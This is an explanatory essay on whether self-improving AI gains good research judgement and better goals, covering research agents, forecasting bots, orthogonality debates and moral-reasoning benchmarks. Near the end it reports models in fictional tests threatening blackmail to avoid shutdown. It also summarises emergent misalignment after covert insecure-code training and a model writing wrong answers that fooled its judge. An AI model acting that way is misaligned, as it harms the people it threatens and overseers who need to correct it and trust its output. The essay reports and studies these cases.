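An AI reviewer that saw only the agents' finished papers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewer had listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

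If models can recognise bad research more easily than they can produce good research, a self-improving system could use that difference for training. Song and colleagues measured this kind of difference, called the generation–verification gap, in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of one in research but can't confirm it, because both papers reviewed in their study were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

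A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better working in OpenAI's own harness. It found a dataset with real changes for the detection question, which the first agent had mostly neglected to do. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving little for testing its chosen method on a larger scale or writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. The results may soon be out of date, though. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 produced clearly worse papers, so a model that reasons better might produce better ones.

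People had chosen the question in both of these experiments. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly chose its own question and turned it into a complete paper. AI reviewers considered the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent did, so people still had considerable influence over its direction.

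### Research inside the AI companies

Agents do better in the companies' everyday research, where tasks are shorter and people can step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

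Success varied widely between kinds of work, and how easy the work is to check doesn't fully explain the differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analysis and 69% for communication, although code is easier to check with tests than analysis is. The standard of success probably also differs, since a clear message about an experiment can be adequate even if the experiment was a bad idea.

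OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas behind recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

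Researchers at OpenAI still complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. These recollections come from employees of the company that makes the agents, but they suggest a change since the summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning was still a rare use of agents between January and August.

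Epoch tried to automate some of its staff's work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability, still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

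Weak judgement in AI may not slow the loop much while people supply the judgement it lacks. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own research that month.

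Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the 80% from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. The finding also covers only tasks that are easy to measure. If it is right, a company's models can improve quickly on such tasks even with poor research taste. It doesn't show that their taste is improving as quickly.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the best evidence that models can acquire good judgement outside mathematics and programming. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

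| Period | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

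In September 2026, bots took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in another contest, the Metaculus Cup. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reached a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark, which compares AI with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

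Some of this success comes from doing more research, not from judging it better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster writes that he still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, because people know from experience how things tend to go. But he now considers such judgement less important than he used to. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, and a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots, so he has an interest in their success.

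*Not So Fast* is by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has the opposite interest. In its work for clients, the company hasn't found language models to be as good as superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. People forecast distant events less reliably as well. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away.

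Forecasting also has far more feedback than research does. Every tournament question gets an answer by a set date. Developers can test a bot on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand and comparing its forecast with what happened, then change its instructions and run it again. People can't repeat a forecast this way because they would remember the result. The bots' progress therefore fits the pattern in mathematics and programming, where models improve quickly once there are many answers to learn from.

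To choose a research project, the coding agent has to forecast how much better its next version would be if it built a new memory than if it spent the same resources on something else. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls such questions conditional, and reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought models were worse at these questions than the best superforecasters.

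Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an agent that wants to know what causes what. Suppose the laboratories that use an expensive training method also have the most computing power. The agent could then correctly predict that laboratories using the method will produce stronger models, even if the method contributes nothing. To find out what the method contributes, the agent would have to compare training runs with and without it, but good judgement was supposed to help it avoid such expensive experiments.

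### Knowing when not to answer

Good judgement also includes recognising what one doesn't know. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and a test of OpenAI's models the following month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess at factual questions. It took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often the model had given a wrong answer instead of declining to answer:

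| Model | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

If two models each failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% would give about two. All four models are among the most capable of late 2026, so a difference in general ability can't account for such a wide range of rates.

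Training is a more likely cause. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If wrong answers lose a point, the same guess averages −0.8. A self-improving system that kept whatever raised its score would learn to make such guesses under the first rule and to refuse under the second, even with the same information.

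Caution seems to increase with ability when a task rewards it. In an experiment Clark describes, models had to make estimates using a simulator that was wrong in places. The strongest models worked out where it was accurate and relied on it less elsewhere, while older and open-weight models did not. Trusting the simulator everywhere would have made the estimates worse, so models had to judge the evidence well to succeed at this task.

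## Whether greater intelligence would lead to better goals

A system that forecasts well and picks good research projects is better at achieving its goals, but the goals themselves may be no better than before. Philosophers have long disagreed about how reason relates to goals. David Hume thought that reason can tell people how to satisfy their desires but cannot condemn the desires themselves. If he is right, a self-improving system could become vastly more intelligent and keep a terrible goal. Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires people to act morally, in which case the system's goals might improve as it became more intelligent.

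### The orthogonality thesis

Most writers on AI risk side with Hume. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the standard form of their view, the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Bostrom imagines AI systems whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the usual example. If it were superintelligent, it might turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

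Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill works the same way whatever the end is. For example, a program that finds the fastest route across a city is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a bank robber.

One objection is that a very intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would change what it wanted. Hume's view blocks this, because he held that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

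- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs urged.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will occur on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, an agent could plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts, if such facts exist.

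This makes the thesis hard to refute, since Bostrom can assign any link between reason and morality to a faculty outside "intelligence". It also makes the thesis less informative about minds that have that faculty.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The second exception matters for self-improvement because it shows that some combinations of intelligence and goals are possible but unstable.

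### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. It would be true whether 999 of every 1,000 ways of building a superintelligence gave it decent goals or dreadful ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility but then rely on a claim about likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than their argument warrants. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

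The orthogonality thesis is difficult to deny as a claim about possibility. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defines an intelligent system as one that achieves its goals effectively in general situations, however it works inside. Under that definition, denying that an intelligent system could have the goal of making paperclips means claiming that no engineers, however skilled and patient, could ever build a system that makes paperclips effectively in general situations. It is hard to see what would stop them. The stronger objections are therefore about which kinds of mind people or self-improving systems are likely to build.

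### If reason constrains values

The philosopher David Chalmers took the Kantian possibility seriously in 2010, although he was more sympathetic to Hume. If more intelligent systems are also more rational, and some values are irrational, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject the values its makers gave it. If Kant was also right that a fully rational agent is fully moral, Good's intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers pointed out that this would be a mixed blessing for the designers, because later systems might have better values but nobody could reliably choose those values in advance.

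Chalmers also questioned the common assumption that an AI keeps its goals separate from its reasoning, as Omohundro's agent does. Such systems are certainly possible, at least on a small scale, but Chalmers thought it far from obvious that every AI would work this way, that people do, or that it is a good way to build AI. A language model, for example, has no separate list of goals, and training that changes its knowledge can also change its habits. The retrained versions of GPT-4.1 showed that the change can be for the worse.

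Chalmers acknowledged several gaps in the Kantian argument. A system might be intelligent without being rational, and Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. Even if intelligence influences values, it might not make them more moral.

Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) describes another route from intelligence to shared values. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with almost any goal. Superintelligent systems trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, which might transform what they want. People don't understand the universe completely, so they can't rule this out and have no good way to estimate how likely it is.

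### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize how writers on AI risk use the orthogonality thesis. The usual argument, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and that superintelligent AI could therefore end humanity. They accept both premises, but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". A system would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

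Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that considers only chess moves is like the soldier and threatens nobody. It becomes dangerous when it looks beyond the game and works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power, or if nobody were left to switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would never consider whether winning at chess is worth so much. It seems arbitrary to them that, in the standard story, a vastly improved Go program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

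The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the program can consider both thoughts without accepting them. He points out that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "useful for winning at Go" to this program, it will reject the idea that anything else is more important, because in that sense the idea is false. It will also use its current goal to judge any replacement, which is the usual argument for goal preservation.

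He adds a case that resembles Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser agrees in order to protect the paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not recognise, by some more fundamental standard, that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his critics dispute.

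Müller and Cannon's examples support Häggström more than they intended. An adult lets a child win at chess because the adult already cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. A general gives up a battle because she already wants to win the war. In both cases, a person judges one aim by another. Reflecting in this way could greatly change an agent with many half-formed aims, but an agent with a single precise aim would have no other aim to judge it by.

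Much therefore depends on which kind of agent self-improvement produces. Present-day language models look more like the agent with many aims, since their choices on some subjects take several rankings to describe. But if Omohundro was right that self-improving systems settle on one utility function, they would lose the inner conflicts that lead people to reconsider their goals. Becoming more consistent could then make a system less able to improve its goals. However, *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that there is a realistic possibility that conflicting goals would leave a superintelligent AI unable to act at all.

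### Moral skill without moral motives

A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at moral reasoning, as at everything else. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts this but argues that it doesn't tell us how the system would behave. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is compatible with greater intelligence bringing greater moral skill. A paperclip maximiser might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best papers on ethics without having any goal of acting on them. Moral skill might even help it make paperclips, since knowing what people consider right would make it easier to reassure them.

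The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, sees a closer connection. Railton suggests that a mind learns to notice morally relevant facts in much the same way as other relevant facts. If so, it might be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging its general problem-solving ability. He supports this partly with research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In a summary of the paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception.

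Aaronson's example is weak evidence about AI. Many scientists had personal reasons to oppose a regime that persecuted their colleagues, and nearly all of them had grown up caring about other people. Their intelligence may have helped them apply that concern without being its source. Railton's argument is more serious because it is about how minds learn. Dung replies that a system can have moral ability without being motivated to act morally. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but Railton claims only that moral sensitivity is likely to develop. If learning to understand others usually involves coming to care about them, well-meaning superintelligences could be common even though ones without good intentions are possible.

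Dung says that evidence against the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. Some systems have become extremely good at a pointless activity, moving in circles forever to collect points in video games.

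These systems were narrow, however, and Dung leaves open whether an arbitrary reward could also teach a system to handle the full range of complicated real-world tasks. The argument also treats the reward as the system's goal, but training may instead give the system the goal of pursuing something that merely accompanied the reward.

### Goals too complicated to write down

The best-developed argument that superintelligence would tend towards ethics starts from the practical problem that nobody can write down a complicated goal in full. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows that this is true even of making paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would need to know whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether an object is still a paperclip if no paper or people remain to make it useful. Its designers could answer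 only some of these questions beforehand, so the system would have to learn the rest of its goal.

Learning a final goal seems impossible, a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a system revises its goal to meet some further standard, that standard was already its final goal. Without such a standard, the revision is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing.

His solution is to have the system seek coherence, so that its goals and beliefs fit together and support one another. Coherence can guide reasoning, but it is too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to reason this way when they work out what they really want. Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good company over money, and readers think his values have improved as well as changed. Even if Scrooge wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is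 most of the task.

Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics in four steps:

1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals it will have later. In an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan against her own future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.
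2. Software can copy, divide and merge itself. For such a system there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so it has to treat both as continuing its project.
3. The same holds in the other direction. The system is itself continuing a project that its human designers began, so their intentions help to determine what its goal is. A paperclip maximiser would realise that people want paperclips in order to clip paper.
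4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's. The system ends up looking for the goal that best fits everyone's, and Petersen thinks that this more or less is ethical reasoning.

The third step is the weakest. Knowing where a goal came from gives an agent a reason to respect its makers' intentions only if it already cares about those intentions, and coherence alone doesn't require it to care. A woman born into a family feud, for example, may understand exactly what her grandparents wanted from her and still want no part in it. Petersen himself quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Circular preferences raised the same problem, because consistency did not determine which preference to give up.

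Petersen also allows for an exception, in which designers specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the system has nothing to learn about its goal. If such a system could become superintelligent, his argument would give no reason to expect it to be ethical. He puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30%, mainly because so many separate claims have to be true. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true.

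Petersen later had less confidence in the argument, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) calls the comfort it offered "pretty cold". The paper also describes a further danger for any system that can revise its final goals. People who can't get something sometimes decide that they never wanted it. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. A coding agent that kept failing to prevent crashes could make its goals and beliefs fit together by deciding that crashes don't matter, which would make it more coherent but leave it with worse goals.

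A system can avoid this by changing only its beliefs about its goal, like the agent whose fixed goal is to do what people want.

### The Superwisdom argument

None of these arguments begins with self-improvement itself. Max Abecassis's *The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025) does, and claims to derive both an integrated mind and sound judgement from it. Abecassis is an inventor with 51 US patents, and he wrote the essay with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and posted it on the forum LessWrong. His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

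1. A self-improving system must tell changes that make it better from changes that make it worse.
2. To do this, it must recognise objective value, which Abecassis finds in elegance, efficiency and whatever sustains complex systems.
3. A single faculty recognises value of every kind, whether in logic, beauty or ethics.
4. The system will therefore judge its own goals by the same standard, and will recognise an arbitrary or destructive goal as a defect.
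5. Keeping a goal that it recognises as defective would be a contradiction, so it will give the goal up.

Abecassis concludes that a superintelligence would protect living things and humanity, and that trying to control it is the greatest danger.

The first step is true, but a fixed criterion is enough to satisfy it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved for 80 rounds using the number of programming tasks it solved as its criterion. Abecassis would answer that a system cannot improve indefinitely unless it can also evaluate its criteria. That may be true, but it can evaluate them by checking whether they serve its goal, without considering whether the goal matters. A coding agent whose goal is working software can do this when it repairs its tests.

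The second step fails because efficiency is not the same as value. Hexagonal cells need about 7% less wall than square ones to enclose the same area (Abecassis says 15%), which makes them better if the purpose is to save wax. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, which suits a storage tank but not a radiator, which needs a large surface. Efficiency depends on a purpose, so it cannot determine which purposes are good. The ability to sustain complexity is no better as a moral standard, because harmful things can also be complex. The malaria parasite has an elaborate life cycle in two hosts, and software for defrauding pensioners could be highly sophisticated.

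Abecassis says that language models appreciate mathematical elegance and the proportions of the golden ratio without explicit training, and he takes this as evidence for a single faculty. But the models were trained on a great deal of human writing that praises both. The experiments with self-improving systems suggest that judgement is much less unified than he supposes. Hyperagents, for example, developed largely separate methods for reviewing papers and designing robot rewards.

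A deeper problem with the fourth step is that every final goal lacks a further justification, since a goal that had one would be a means to something else. This lack is what makes a goal seem arbitrary, so if arbitrariness were a defect, the goal of preserving complex life would have it too.

Even an agent that considered its goal arbitrary might keep it. A football fan may know that she supports her club only because she was born near its ground, and still be miserable when it loses. She would contradict herself only if she also believed that the club deserved everyone's support.

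*Notes on Superwisdom & Moral RSI* also uses the word "superwisdom" but makes a more modest claim. It proposes that people should aim for AI that improves itself morally, and bases this on a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. But it says that intelligence alone is not enough for moral agreement. On that view, people have to work towards superwisdom, and self-improvement does not produce it automatically.

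### Moral truths, and whether a machine would act on them

The hope that intelligence leads to good goals usually combines three claims, which Häggström separates:

| Claim | Name of the view | What could happen if only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Some things are objectively right or wrong | Moral realism | The system has no moral facts to discover |
| A sufficiently intelligent system would find out which | Moral cognitivism, as Häggström uses the term | The facts exist, but the system never learns them |
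| Knowing this would make it act accordingly | Moral internalism | The system knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway |

Dung calls the combination a "tall order". He cites a 2020 survey of philosophers that covered two of the views. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey shows that the combination is far from the default view, though it doesn't settle whether the combination is correct.

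Dung also argues that internalism would offer little protection even if it were true. Internalism is a view about which statements count as genuine moral judgements, and it doesn't limit what a machine does. For example, a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making a genuine moral judgement when he calls something wrong, perhaps because he only means that other people call it wrong. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

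Many internalists hold weaker versions of internalism, in which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can override that motivation. A superintelligence might not meet these conditions.

The third claim therefore has to be stronger than internalism as philosophers usually understand it. Moral knowledge would have to change the behaviour of any sufficiently intelligent system, whatever the system wanted before. Kant's followers may believe something like this about rational agents, but it directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, so supporters need an independent argument for it.

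Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a self-improving system's goal as a point that may move as the system reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, whereas the three claims together imply that it always ends at the one correct morality. It might also have a limited number of resting places, some good and some bad, or never settle. If there are several, designers would have to start the goal close enough to a good one for it to move there. Neither Häggström nor his critics offer a way to find out how many resting places there are.

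Even a system that reached the correct morality might not be good for people. Häggström recounts Bostrom's argument that if pleasure were the only thing of value, a superintelligence acting on this would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so people would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way while the rest of the accessible universe, around a hundred billion galaxies, is used to produce pleasure.

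An Oxford University Press publication raises the same worry about cosmic purposes. A superintelligence designed to be friendly might discover a higher purpose in which people play no part, and reluctantly set them aside. Anyone who hopes machines will discover the true morality risks not liking it.

### Whether philosophical skill will keep up

If good goals do depend on getting difficult philosophical questions right, a system could still acquire the necessary skill too late. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, has worried about this for years. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019), he argues that deciding how to direct humanity's future requires solving many philosophical problems besides how to make AI safe. He considers several ways to solve them, such as pausing technological development until people know far more philosophy,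 or working out how philosophy makes progress (metaphilosophy) and programming an AI to do philosophy. He thinks each has drawbacks and none is an easy solution.

Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Wei Dai, considers whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. There are good reasons to expect a lag. Software can check mathematical proofs automatically and in large numbers, but nothing comparable exists for arguments about what people owe to future generations. Companies also earn more from software than from ethics. And people understand how science works fairly well, but understand much less about how philosophy works, so they hardly know what to train a model to do in philosophy.

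Developers could train a model in philosophy on human approval, but it might learn to win approval with wrong answers. Zhou's small model learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted when it was given mathematics problems. An experimenter can find such errors in mathematics by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. If a model learned philosophy from people's reactions, it could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and nobody would have a set of correct answers to check it against.

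A lag would matter most if a system had to settle philosophical questions as part of its work. Suppose the coding agent aims to do what people want and is now designing its own successors. It may have to decide whether a copy of a person's mind counts as a person, or how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. If it answers badly and then protects its goals from change, every later version may inherit the mistake.

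Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It argues that AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know philosophical truths. It describes a future in which improved versions of today's models are wise and reflective and make competent philosophical decisions, though they leave many questions unanswered. It also considers the possibility that superintelligence will bring philosophical competence by default.

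Both sides could be right, because Wei Dai's worry is about timing. If a system can make irreversible decisions in 2030 but doesn't become a good philosopher until 2035, it won't be able to undo the decisions it made in between. Forethought recommends working to make AI good at philosophy sooner.

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI with better philosophical and strategic judgement than people might find it hard to justify deferring to them. A commenter replied that this may rely on picturing AI systems as natural agents, when people design them. Dung's distinction between skill and motive supports the reply, because an AI could be the best philosopher in the world and still want to defer to people, or to make paperclips.

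## Whether moral judgement has improved with capability in current models

A language model can know what people consider right, reason carefully about a hard case, and still act badly. Researchers have tested models' moral knowledge, reasoning and behaviour, and found that a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

### Knowing what people consider right

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of moral knowledge led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard. His team asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral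 actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

A high correlation can hide such gaps because the numbers don't have to match. If people rate three actions −2, 0 and 2, and a model predicts −4, 1 and 4, the correlation is 0.99 even though every prediction is wrong. The models could evidently predict which actions people think are better, but not by how much. That matters when weighing a small lie against a small unkindness. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed.

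### Reasoning about hard cases

People often rate models' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a separate experiment, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

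The word "perceived" in the paper's title matters because the raters had no correct answers to check against and may have rewarded good writing. The same problem arose in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style and notes that the study used only ten pairs of texts, with the human ones written by university undergraduates. Comparing a model with Appiah is a much harder test, but it still measures readers' impressions of the advice.

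*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. It contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, the AI has to act, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for judging the reasoning about each dilemma, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. A perfect score requires meeting every positive criterion and none of the negative ones.

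To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. These arguments were about 500 words long and scored well below perfect. A longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers also report a score corrected for length, which halves a model's score if it writes twice as much.

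The researchers found that neither scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and training, nor scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well a model did at moral reasoning. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is the most direct evidence on whether moral reasoning improves with general ability, and it counts against a simple link. But the main scores are based on the models' written thinking, and for closed models the researchers could usually see only a summary. A summary may leave out considerations the model took into account, so the scores could understate the moral reasoning of some of the most capable models.

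The test also rewards thoroughness more than wisdom. Nearly 39% of the criteria concern identifying what is morally relevant, and 24% concern how the considerations fit together. In a smaller test of five ethical theories, models did best with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause, and Kant's ethics of duty. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of common training methods.

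### Knowing better and doing worse

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reasoning that often preceded these threats. The model had the relevant moral knowledge, since it noted that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but it called this an ethical grey area and went ahead because being shut down would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal.

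Greater ability did not reliably prevent such behaviour either. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to it than Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time.

Training can also make a model's conduct worse in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave people. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's motives.

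Such training can change a model's conduct without reducing its ability, since most of the narrowly trained versions of GPT-4.1 kept their mathematics scores.

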